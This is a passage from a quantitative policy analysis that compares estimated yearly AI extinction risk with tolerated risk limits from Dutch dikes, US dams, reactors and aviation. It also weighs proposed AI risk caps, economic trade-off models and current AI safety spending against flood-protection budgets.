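The risk gap is an estimated yearly risk divided by the tolerated yearly risk. Three estimates cover most of the published range: 0.005% (the superforecasters' median), about 0.1% (a 10% probability spread over a century) and about 1% (the same probability spread over a decade). The tolerated yearly risk is either 1 in 10,000, the figure in the name of the old Dutch standard, or 1 in 100,000, the highest yearly risk of drowning that Dutch law now allows for a person behind a dike.

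| Estimated yearly risk | Example | Gap against 1 in 10,000 | Gap against 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | Ord, 2020 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | Hubinger, 2026 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only one of the six results is below 1. At the 1 in 10,000 level, the superforecasters' estimate is half the tolerated risk, so someone who trusts it would conclude that AI already meets the standard. At the 1 in 100,000 level, the same estimate is five times too high. The two larger estimates exceed the tolerated risk at both levels, by a ratio ten times as high at the stricter one.

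### Why the stricter level fits extinction

Human extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, each person's risk would be about a hundred times the flood death risk for people protected under the old dike standard.

The right-hand column of the table is therefore the like-for-like comparison. A stricter comparison could also be reasonable. Against the Dutch limit of 1 in a million for hazardous industry, the three gaps are factors of 50, 1,000 and 10,000.

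For catastrophes that some people survive, the gap depends on how many die. The 2026 expert panel's estimate implies that an average person's yearly risk of death is between 0.014% and 0.14%, which is 14 to 140 times the tolerated 1 in 100,000. Estimates that include a permanent loss of control are harder to compare, because there is no tolerated level for outcomes in which people lose control but live. If such outcomes made up half of a 0.1% yearly risk, the remaining risk of death would be 50 times the tolerated level.

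The gaps are also based on yearly averages. If a 10% risk fell entirely within three years, the gap would be about 3,500 during those years and close to zero the rest of the time.

### Societal-risk limits carried out to eight billion deaths

An individual-risk limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, if applied to extinction, would allow a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that all 8 billion people die at once. That is an expected 80,000 deaths a year, though the event would probably never happen. No regulator would accept that from one plant or dam, and societal-risk limits exist to prevent it.

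The US dam agencies' guideline limits expected deaths to 0.001 a year, so the permitted yearly probability of a disaster is 0.001 divided by the number of people it would kill. For a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, that is 1 in 8 trillion.

The British limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide by the Health and Safety Executive. The guide treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This is a single point on the graph, so extending the limit to larger accidents requires choosing a slope. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely (α = 1), the limit is 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the American figure. For 8 billion deaths, that is a probability of 1 in 800 billion a year.

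The Dutch line for hazardous industry is much steeper, with α = 2. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants, which Koessler and colleagues quote, is the same line in different notation.

| Limit | Where the regulator set it | α | Permitted yearly probability of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transport of dangerous substances, "unacceptable" level | 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 80 billion |
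| UK major industrial accidents | 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 800 billion |
| US federal dams | 0.001 expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Dutch hazardous industry and nuclear plants | 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths | 2 | 1 in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) |

Against the dam guideline, even the superforecasters' estimate leaves a gap of 400 million.

The limits probably cannot be extrapolated this far. The British figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and was set for 50 deaths. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times that. Over a range that wide, the slope matters more than the starting point. Raising α by only 0.1 cuts the permitted probability by a factor of between six and seven, and nobody has a principled reason for preferring 1.0 to 1.1. Regulators disagree widely even about accidents of the size they had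 in mind. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

The limits also apply to each installation separately. Suppose a country has 1,000 dams that each just meet the guideline. Together they cause one expected death a year, and the country accepts that total. If the world accepted the same total from AI as a whole, the permitted probability of extinction would be 1 in 8 billion a year, a thousand times the figure in the table. Regulators do make this adjustment when they widen the scope of a rule. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration used to limit each of three dangers from a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

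In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, mostly from supervolcanoes. That is about 1 in a million per year, or 8 million times the risk that the dam guideline would permit from AI. A limit on added risk can be lower than the natural background risk, but nobody could ever show that a technology met a limit so far below it.

Still, every regulator in the table requires larger accidents to be rarer. Setting the tolerated risk of extinction at the individual limit of 1 in 100,000 ignores this, so that level is probably too loose. How much too loose is a matter of judgement, because the regulators' formulas aren't reliable for accidents that large. The gaps of 5, 100 and 1,000 are therefore best read as the low end of what existing safety rules imply.

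### Russell's threshold for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a level between the two extremes. Whitworth's late-2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, gives his reasoning. If the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, Russell says, then the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

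Multiplying Russell's limit by his ratio gives the AI risk he must have in mind. 1 in 100 million times 100,000 is 0.1% a year, and 1 in a billion times a million is also 0.1%. Over a century, that is about a 10% chance of extinction, the same as Ord's estimate. This is low for Russell's purpose, since the interview mentions estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies, and a risk of 0.1% a year would take almost 290 years to reach 25%. If the 10% applies to the next decade, the AI risk is 1 million to 10 million times his limit.

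Russell used a different ratio at an AI summit in New Delhi a few months later. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that some companies admit to a 10–20% risk of extinction, that engineers at leading laboratories had privately told him 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He seems to have divided probabilities of 10% and 50% by the annual limit of 1 in 100 million, but those probabilities cover a whole period. Over a decade, they are equivalent to 1.05% and 6.7% a year, so the correct factors are about 1 million and 7 million. Russell's factors would be right only if all the danger fell within one year.

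This slip matters less than the choice of starting point, because 1 in 10 million is a very demanding standard for a reactor. The US goal for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the French level is 1 in 100,000. Russell sets the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. Starting from the American goal, that would give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the same range as the individual risk that remains under the Dutch standards. A yearly AI risk of 0.1% would then exceed the limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the rest of his ratio comes from the strict reactor figure.

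The factor of 10 to 100 is lenient toward AI. If a meltdown eventually killed 4,000 people, a common estimate for Chernobyl, extinction would kill 2 million times as many. A regulator who required accidents to be rarer in proportion to their death toll would tighten the limit from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 trillion.

Russell may not be deriving his limit from reactors. The columnist Koch reports a version in which the accepted risk of a meltdown is 1 in a million, ten times higher than in the interview, yet the accepted risk of extinction is still 1 in 100 million, "like an asteroid". In testimony that the magazine PC Gamer quotes, he again says that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. His figure for extinction stays about the same, and the comparison with asteroids may be its best support. Ord estimates the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million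 per century, which is 1 in 100 million a year. A rule that companies may not expose humanity to more danger than asteroids do is easy to state and hard to call extreme. A critic could reply that supervolcanoes are also natural and about a hundred times more dangerous on Ord's figures, so a rule based on natural risks could just as well permit 1 in a million a year.

Whitworth also records a comparison with aviation, in which the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands. The FAA limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. A plane that stayed in the air all year would fly 8,760 hours, so its yearly risk from such a failure would be about 1 in 114,000. That is very close to the Dutch limit for floods, although the FAA's hourly figure looks thousands of times stricter. The FAA applies its limit to each type of failure separately, so the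 plane's total risk would be higher.

### A cap of 1% a month for each company

In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a far looser limit. *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI development, and the option it considers ideal is a maximum level of risk. Independent assessors with the same access to each company as its employees would estimate the existential risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The example rule requires each company to cause less than 1% existential risk per month.

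The monthly figure compounds quickly. The chance that one company causes a catastrophe within a year is

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4%

With three companies at the cap, and independent risks, there are 36 company-months in a year, and the chance is

1 − 0.99^36 = 30.4%

The estimated risk from one company is about 11,000 times the tolerated level of 1 in 100,000, and the risk from all three is about 30,000 times that level. The three together would exceed the looser of Russell's limits by a factor of 30 million.

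The 1% monthly cap per company comes from a scenario in which the group assumes that AI, developed at full speed, would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every cognitive task. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%. It thinks the risk could fall to around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China, if companies had to demonstrate safety before proceeding. A 1% monthly risk at each of three companies over 18 months gives a total risk of 42% (1 − 0.99^54), close to the group's 40%. Without the rule, the 75% would correspond to about 2.5% per company per month, so the cap would remove a little over half of the monthly risk.

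But slowing down takes time, and the group estimates that the United States could slow by at most a year or so before China caught up. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months instead of 18, three companies at 1% a month would produce a 60% total risk. Keeping the total to 40% would require a monthly cap of about 0.6% per company. The cap also applies to each company separately, so it doesn't limit the total. Ten companies at 1% a month would have a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Reactor goals have the same weakness, but here the individual limits are large enough for the sum to matter immediately.

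AI Futures Project concedes that the threshold is "enormously high" and contrasts it with the FAA's 1 in a billion, but gives two reasons why a stricter one may not be feasible. First, the United States cannot control what other countries do, so a very strict American limit might only give China the lead. AI Futures Project says the limit should tighten if China adopts similar rules. Second, new algorithms and much more capable systems would arrive so rapidly during an intelligence explosion that even 1% a month might be extremely difficult to achieve.

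Russell's number is a judgement about how much risk humanity should accept, while the 1% is a guess at the lowest risk that one government could achieve on its own. Dutch law also separates what is acceptable from what is feasible now, setting a flood standard and giving dike managers until 2050 to meet it. But the country would recover from a flood in 2040, whereas an AI takeover during the transition would make the eventual standard irrelevant. Feasibility can therefore explain why a government might settle for a 1% cap, but it gives no reason to call the remaining risk tolerable.

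Nobody could enforce either number today. The proposal depends on assessors who can produce trustworthy estimates, and AI Futures Project notes that the existing outside risk report by METR contains no quantitative risk estimate. Takeover also needs a definition. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, may come long after governments have lost the power to respond, while an early one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, is vaguer and harder to agree on.

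### Whether AI should face the same limits

All of these gaps rest on the assumption that a society should tolerate no more risk from AI than from dikes or reactors. Experts are ambivalent about this assumption. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists from government, companies, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The specialists mildly agreed, with a mean of 0.61, that limits on AI risk should draw on those of other safety-critical industries. They agreed slightly more, with a mean of 0.82, that existing limits from those industries might not apply to AI.

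The two answers are compatible, because the first statement specified that the borrowed limits would be "adapted to AI systems" and the second said only that something "might" be the case. The survey therefore supports using other industries' limits as a starting point, but gives little support for copying a number unchanged. Expert opinion and cost-benefit analysis scored almost the same as borrowing (0.63 and 0.59). Inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, scored −0.02. That result is a problem for the Dutch scale of tolerable risks, which starts from accident statistics of this kind.

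The specialists surveyed were more confident that there should be some level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), and that different harms need different limits (1.22). Russell also told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. But the specialists were neutral (0.00) on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule such as "no release above the limit".

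The most serious objection to tolerating only as much risk from AI as from a reactor is that tolerated risk depends on benefits, and AI might bring far larger ones. Koessler and colleagues accept this principle and argue that benefits should always count when someone sets a risk limit, though they note that regulators usually ignore benefits when enforcing one. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate how much risk a given benefit justifies. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, measuring benefits by company revenue, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue misses much of the value of scientific advances.

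Charles Jones, the economist who modelled spending on AI risk in 2025, had worked out the trade-off a year earlier in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Suppose AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. Let *v* be the value people place on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. Running AI for one more year gains them *g* and costs them δ × *v*, both measured in years of consumption. They should therefore continue as long as

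δ < *g* / *v*

Jones takes *v* to be about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10% a year, people should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%, which is 1,700 times the Dutch flood limit.

How long they should keep accepting it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones sets the risk at 1% a year, so they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last (logarithmic utility), *v* rises slowly. They would run AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after running an extinction risk of about 4%. Economists still disagree about the value of relative risk aversion, so the same assumptions about AI can justify either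 a large risk or a much smaller one.

The formula can also be used to find how much growth would justify a given risk limit. With *v* at 6, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right only if AI adds about 0.006% to yearly growth. Someone who thinks AI will bring even modest prosperity, and that this prosperity can't be had without the risk, can't consistently defend the dike standard.

Jones's model becomes even more permissive if AI also saves lives, because the gains and losses are then both measured in lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, the average person's yearly risk of death would fall by 0.075 percentage points. Counting only that benefit, an extinction risk of 0.075% a year would break even, which is 75 times the Dutch limit.

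The tolerated risk is 0.17% even at growth of 1% a year, far above any engineering standard. The weakest argument from defenders of a strict limit is therefore that growth of 10% is speculative, although it is. Their better argument is that counting deaths one for one hides a difference in what is lost. Most people whom new medicines would save are old and would gain some years, whereas extinction takes all the remaining years of everyone alive and prevents every later generation from existing.

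Consent is another difficulty, because the model treats humanity as a single person who weighs their own gains against their own danger. The owners of AI companies would receive a disproportionate share of the gains, while everyone would share the danger. For the same reason, the Dutch scale is ten times stricter for a factory than for flooding.

The strongest answer is that a society may be able to get the benefits without accepting all of the risk. In the basic model the yearly risk is fixed, so a society gains nothing by waiting and can only run AI or stop. If several years of safety work could reduce the risk tenfold, a society could avoid most of the danger by delaying the benefits rather than giving them up. The US nuclear regulator reasoned similarly when it compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate the same electricity. For AI, the alternative to a dangerous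 system now may be a safer one later. Large benefits then justify a high risk only to the extent that the risk cannot be reduced without an unacceptable sacrifice.

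## What is spent on protection now, and what scaling it up implies

Applying the proportional rule requires knowing how much a country already spends on protection and which risk that money reduces. Neither is easy to establish, even for the Dutch dikes.

### Dutch water spending

The Netherlands now spends about 1% of GDP, or just over 11 billion euros a year, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). In September 2026 Co Verdaas, the Delta Commissioner, who coordinates the national programme against floods and drought, called on the government to raise this to at least 2%. He expects some climate damage even then.

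IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* describes the resulting 22 billion euros as the price of flood safety, which is almost certainly too narrow a label. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *De Staat van Ons Water 2025* (2026) also gives 11 billion euros, but as the cost of all Dutch water management in 2025, including drinking water and sewage. The regional water boards accounted for 4.7 billion of this, drinking-water companies and municipalities for 2.1 billion each, the ministry for 1.9 billion, and the provinces for the rest. The commissioner's total may have a slightly different scope, but flood defence alone can't cost 11 billion if the whole water system costs that much.

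His proposals also go beyond dikes. The largest item with a published price is a new pumping complex at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast. It would protect 4 million people and, according to IamExpat, cost 1.4 to 2.3 billion euros. Other proposals would store more fresh water for dry summers or change which crops farmers grow where salt water is creeping in.

*Bekostiging waterbeheer* (Wienhoven, Briene and colleagues, 2012) estimated that Dutch governments would spend 20.1 billion euros on water between 2009 and 2015, excluding drinking water. Of that, 5.9 billion (29%) would go to flood defences, or about 1 billion a year. In 2025, water management excluding drinking water cost about 8.9 billion euros. If flood defence still accounts for 29% of the total, it costs about 2.6 billion euros a year, or roughly 0.25% of GDP.

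The share may have changed since 2012. The ministry's water costs rose by half between 2021 and 2025, partly because of the dike-strengthening programme. But Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro voor waterveiligheid* points to a similar amount. It reports that the Delta Fund, from which the state pays for large water projects, needs about 40 billion euros until 2050, or around 1.6 billion a year. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the fund also pays for freshwater projects and the water boards pay for part of the dikes from their own taxes. Both still suggest that the Dutch spend a few billion euros a year on flood protection, far less than 11 billion.

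The fund has only 28 billion of the 40 billion euros it needs, so current spending is less than the cost of meeting the Dutch standards. Scaling up current spending therefore also scales up the shortfall.

### American dams and reactors

The shortfall is larger for American dams. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials estimated in 2025 that repairing and upgrading the country's non-federal dams would cost about 165 billion dollars, up from about 66 billion in its 2019 estimate. For federal dams, the 2019 figure was about 28 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation has recently had roughly 200 million dollars a year for dam safety, plus 500 million over five years from the 2021 infrastructure law. Even if the Bureau and the Army Corps of Engineers together spent a billion dollars a year, repairing the federal dams would take about 28 years.

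Federal agencies use a guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year to help decide which dams to repair first, but Congress decides how fast they can make the repairs. Applying the proportional rule to dams therefore means choosing whether to use the money Congress provides or the much larger cost of the repairs.

In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off all power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American operators to be able to keep their reactors and spent fuel cool after an extreme event of that kind. The operators bought portable pumps and generators, stored them in protected buildings, and set up two national depots that can send more equipment to any plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, puts the cost at more than 4 billion dollars, or about 40 million per reactor.

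The commission judged the equipment necessary for adequate protection of the public. Under its rules, that judgement exempted the order from the usual test that a new requirement's benefits must justify its cost. What the plants had to be able to do determined the amount spent, which is closer to the meet-the-standard rule than to the proportional rule.

### Spending on AI risk

Spending on AI risk is much smaller and much harder to measure. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a 2025 forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist, puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over 100 million dollars. It gives no source for the figure, which is best treated as a rough guess at spending on work aimed specifically at the most extreme risks.

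Government budgets alone suggest that a broader count would be higher than the forum post's worldwide figure. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, has a budget of about 66 million pounds a year, not far short of that figure. Other governments spend less. The American institute began with about 10 million dollars in 2024, and Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

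Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The foundation that controls OpenAI has pledged $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks combined. OpenAI did not announce how the money would be divided or when it would be spent, so the share that belongs in a total for 2025 or 2026 is unknown.

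The largest gap in the data is what AI companies spend on safety, which they don't publish. Their promises are a poor guide to it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team within a year. If the leading companies together employed 500 people on safety, at a yearly cost of a million dollars each including computing, they would spend 500 million dollars a year, five times the forum post's total.

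Estimates of current spending also depend heavily on what counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it more useful and, arguably, easier to control. Defending a company's servers against theft protects its profits and keeps dangerous systems away from criminals. Counting only research on preventing a loss of human control might give a few hundred million dollars a year for 2025 and 2026, while a broader definition could give several billion.

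Even the generous figure is small compared with total investment in AI. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about 252 billion dollars in 2024, and investment has grown since. If the forum post is right about safety spending that year, safety received one dollar for every 2,500 invested. If the true figure was ten times higher, safety received one dollar for every 250.

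The Dutch spend about one euro in every 400 of their national income on flood defence. The world spent about one dollar in every million of its income on AI safety in 2024, or one in 100,000 if the forum post's figure is ten times too low.

This difference is striking, but it doesn't show how much the world should spend on AI safety. Flood protection consists of thousands of kilometres of earth and concrete that need constant upkeep, while AI safety is mostly research, and good research can be cheap. The proportional rule is justified only if there is a reason to expect the two kinds of spending to be related.

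### Multiplying the Dutch budget by the risk gap

In its crude form, the rule multiplies the Dutch share of GDP by the risk gap:

AI budget as a share of GDP = Dutch protection spending as a share of GDP × risk gap

The table uses the gaps relative to the Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. One column starts from spending on flood defence alone. The other starts from the whole water budget, which someone would probably use if they mistook the 22 billion euros for flood spending.

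| Estimated yearly AI risk | Risk gap | Starting from flood defence (0.25% of GDP) | Starting from all water spending (1% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | 1.25% of GDP | 5% of GDP |
| 0.1% | 100 | 25% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
| 1% | 1,000 | 250% of GDP | 1,000% of GDP |

At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the rule implies spending a quarter of the country's GDP, or all of it if the current spending being scaled up includes sewers and drinking water. At 1% a year, no country could afford the implied spending in either case.

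A large enough danger might justify a very large effort, so an answer isn't wrong merely because it is enormous. The problem is that the rule multiplies a country's spending on sea defences, and that spending depends on how low its land lies, which has no bearing on AI. Switzerland has no coast and spends nothing on sea dikes, so under the rule the Swiss would spend nothing on AI risk, whatever its size. The Dutch would spend a quarter of their income on the same risk.

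The risk gap is also a poor guide to cost, even for floods. Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2025), in *Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty*, model the yearly probability of a flood with a formula that goes back to van Dantzig:

λ = *P*₀ × *e*^(−α(Δ*H* − *h*))

Here *P*₀ is today's flood probability, Δ*H* is how much higher the dike becomes, *h* is how much the sea rises over the same period, and α measures how quickly floods become rarer as the dike rises. With no sea-level rise, the extra height needed to close a risk gap *G* is

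Δ*H* = ln(*G*) / α

Suppose, as on a coast where every further 70 centimetres makes a surge ten times rarer, that α is about 3.3 per metre. Closing a gap of 10 then takes 70 centimetres of extra dike, closing a gap of 100 takes 1.4 metres, and closing a gap of 1,000 takes 2.1 metres. The gap grows a hundredfold while the height only triples. A higher dike needs a wider base, so the cost grows somewhat faster than the height, but nowhere near a hundredfold. (The formula covers only water coming over the top.)

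A government that multiplied its dike budget by 100 to close a hundredfold gap would therefore overspend enormously. For a different hazard, the same increase could be far too small. The cost of closing the gap depends on how much each further reduction in risk costs, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

Speed matters too. In the model by Prins and colleagues, a government that spends *I* on dikes in one year gets only

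*I* − ½ × θ × *I*² / *H*

worth of protection from it, where *H* is the existing stock of protection and θ measures how costly it is to hurry. Each extra euro adds 1 − θ*I*/*H*, which falls to zero once spending reaches *H*/θ. Beyond that point, more money in the same year buys nothing. A country with a large existing stock can use more money at once than a country that is starting from scratch.

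The model is about dikes, but its mechanism probably applies at least as strongly to AI safety. The field has few experienced researchers, and training more takes years. With a budget of a few hundred million dollars now, it could not usefully spend 25% of GDP next year.

### The price of a unit of risk removed

A better version of the proportional rule uses the price of protection instead of the size of the budget. Under this version, a society pays the same price to remove a unit of individual risk from AI as it pays to remove one from floods.

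Omroep Archipel reports that the Dutch dike-strengthening programme, the Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma, will need between 14 and 23 billion euros until 2050, and that about 1,400 kilometres of dike need strengthening by then. That is 10 to 16 million euros per kilometre. At the midpoint of 18.5 billion euros, the cost is 370 million euros a year before interest if the stronger dikes last 50 years.

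The risk this money removes has to be estimated. Kolen and Nicolai's most favourable reading of the official method gives a flood somewhere in the country about every 20 years. If each flood killed 1,836 people, as the 1953 flood did in the Netherlands, the expected toll would be about 92 deaths a year. Roughly 9 million people live on land that could flood, so their average individual risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year.

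If the programme cuts that risk tenfold, it would prevent about 83 expected deaths a year for 370 million euros. That is about 4.5 million euros per expected death prevented, roughly half the value of a statistical life in US policy. The programme would cost 41 euros a year for each of the 9 million people, and removing a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from one person would cost about 45 euros a year.

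If spending could cut AI risk from 1% to 0.1% per decade, the yearly risk would fall from about 0.1% to 0.01%, a reduction of 90 in 100,000. At 45 euros for each reduction of 1 in 100,000, each person should pay about 4,000 euros a year.

For the 18 million people in the Netherlands, that comes to about 72 billion euros a year, or 6.5% of GDP. This is about a quarter of the crude rule's result for the same risk when it started from flood defence alone. Spending the same amount per person worldwide would total about 32 trillion euros a year, nearly a third of world output.

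This total is based on the assumption that protecting twice as many people costs twice as much. That holds for vaccines, which each person needs separately, but a dike costs the same whether a thousand people or a million live behind it. The cost of 45 euros per person therefore depends on how many people live on the land that the programme protects. AI safety is like the dike, because a method for keeping an AI system under control protects the whole world's population at no extra cost per person.

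One could therefore use the cost of the whole programme instead. It costs 370 million euros a year and removes about 0.92 units of risk from everyone it protects. Removing 90 units would cost 98 times as much, or about 36 billion euros a year for the whole world. That is several hundred times the forum post's figure for 2024, but about a thousandth of the previous total.

Even this may scale the wrong quantity. In the formula for dikes, a tenfold cut in flood probability takes the same extra height whether the risk starts at 1 in 100 or at 1 in 1,000, so the cost depends on the factor by which the risk falls. Cutting AI risk from 1% to 0.1% per decade is also a tenfold cut. If AI risk followed the same formula, and a tenfold cut cost as much as the dike programme, it would cost 370 million euros a year.

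| What carries over from the dikes to AI | Calculation | Cost for the whole world, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person of each unit of risk removed | 4,000 euros × 8 billion people | 32 trillion euros |
| Cost of the whole programme per unit of risk removed | 370 million euros × 98 | 36 billion euros |
| Cost of the whole programme for a tenfold cut | 370 million euros × 1 | 370 million euros |

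The three results differ by a factor of almost 90,000, though they come from the same dikes and the same AI risk. The 36 billion figure seems the most natural because it keeps the price per unit and accounts for the fact that one effort can protect everyone. But it assumes that the ninetieth unit of risk costs as much to remove as the first, which is false for dikes.

The flood figures are also uncertain. *Split incentives in property-level flood adaptation across households, insurers and government* (Oerlemans, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard Dutch method with the newer one by Kolen and Nicolai. For individual locations, the newer method typically gives failure probabilities 2 to 10 times lower. If the present flood risk is that much lower, the programme removes that much less of it, and the price per unit of risk removed is 2 to 10 times higher. The price is also too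 low because it assumes every flood would be as deadly as the one in 1953. Forecasts are much better now, so more people would leave in time.

Other choices affect the estimate less. Interest at 3% would roughly double the yearly cost, but dikes protect houses, factories and farmland as well as lives, so attributing the whole cost to the lives saved overstates the cost per life.

Using flood protection spending to estimate AI safety spending assumes that reducing AI risk costs the same as reducing flood risk, but it is unclear how far money can reduce AI risk at all. The cost of flood protection depends on clay, labour and Dutch land, none of which determines the cost of making an AI system safe.

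Flood risk from rising seas also grows slowly. Prins and colleagues cite a global sea level rise of 3.2 to 4.2 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018. On a coast where a 70-centimetre rise makes flooding ten times as likely, a rise of 4 millimetres a year increases the flood probability by about 1.3% a year, and would take 175 years to increase it tenfold. A dike manager can therefore spread the work over decades. The danger from AI could grow much faster, and a price based on a programme that runs until 2050 doesn't include the extra cost of working more quickly.

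## The most that the value of the lives at stake can justify

The value-of-lives rule ignores what dikes cost and starts from the people at risk. It allows spending only while the expected lives saved, priced at the VSL, are worth more than the cost, so the largest possible budget is

maximum budget = VSL × cut in each person's risk of death × population

At a VSL of 10 million dollars, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. US GDP is about 85,000 dollars per person, so that amount is about 1.2 years of GDP, or about 12% of GDP a year if the country spreads the cost over a decade. The total for 340 million Americans is 34 trillion dollars.

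That is a ceiling, and the best budget is usually well below it. Spending may be unable to remove all of the risk, and if it could remove only half, the ceiling would fall to 6% of GDP a year. Spending should also stop once the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, even if the programme as a whole is still worth more than it costs.

Jones opens his 2025 paper with the 100,000-dollar figure and supports it with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the United States lost about 4% of GDP responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier found that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a risk of 0.44%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the 0.3% is roughly the share of Americans who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the precautions averted. Jones also sees little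 sign that 4% was the right amount.

### A 400-billion-dollar programme against three dangers

Shulman and Thornley apply the rule to a concrete list of measures for the US government. The list covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. They claim that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Their calculation then runs as follows:

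1. With the factor of 5/9 that allows for survivors, a cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe cuts each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At 7 million dollars each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to 646 billion dollars.

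The benefit exceeds the cost even though every choice in steps 3 and 4 is pessimistic. With a VSL of 11.8 million dollars, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

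The result depends much more on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by imagining a huge set of worlds that resemble ours and differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

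The programme is also mostly about pandemics. The itemized costs add up to about 320 billion dollars, of which roughly 300 billion would go to vaccines, protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, and similar measures. AI safety and governance would get up to 10 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost for preventing outbreaks the size of Covid-19 alone. If so, their overall result gives little support to the AI spending, which has to pass the test on its own.

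Spending 10 billion dollars would probably reduce the risk enough to be worth it. On the same pessimistic assumptions, it breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10% over a century is about 1.05% over a decade, so the money would have to remove about one part in 700 of the decade's risk. Someone who accepts Ord's figure and thinks safety research works at all should find this easy to believe.

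Under the pessimistic assumptions, removing a full percentage point of risk would be worth about 6.5 trillion dollars to Americans, a fifth of the 34 trillion that the simple multiplication gives. The difference comes from a lower VSL, a catastrophe that some people survive, and a high discount rate, all of which are routine choices. Health policy also routinely values each healthy year of life instead of each life. At 100,000 dollars a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of 412 billion dollars, only just above their upper estimate of the cost.

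### Jones's model of the best budget

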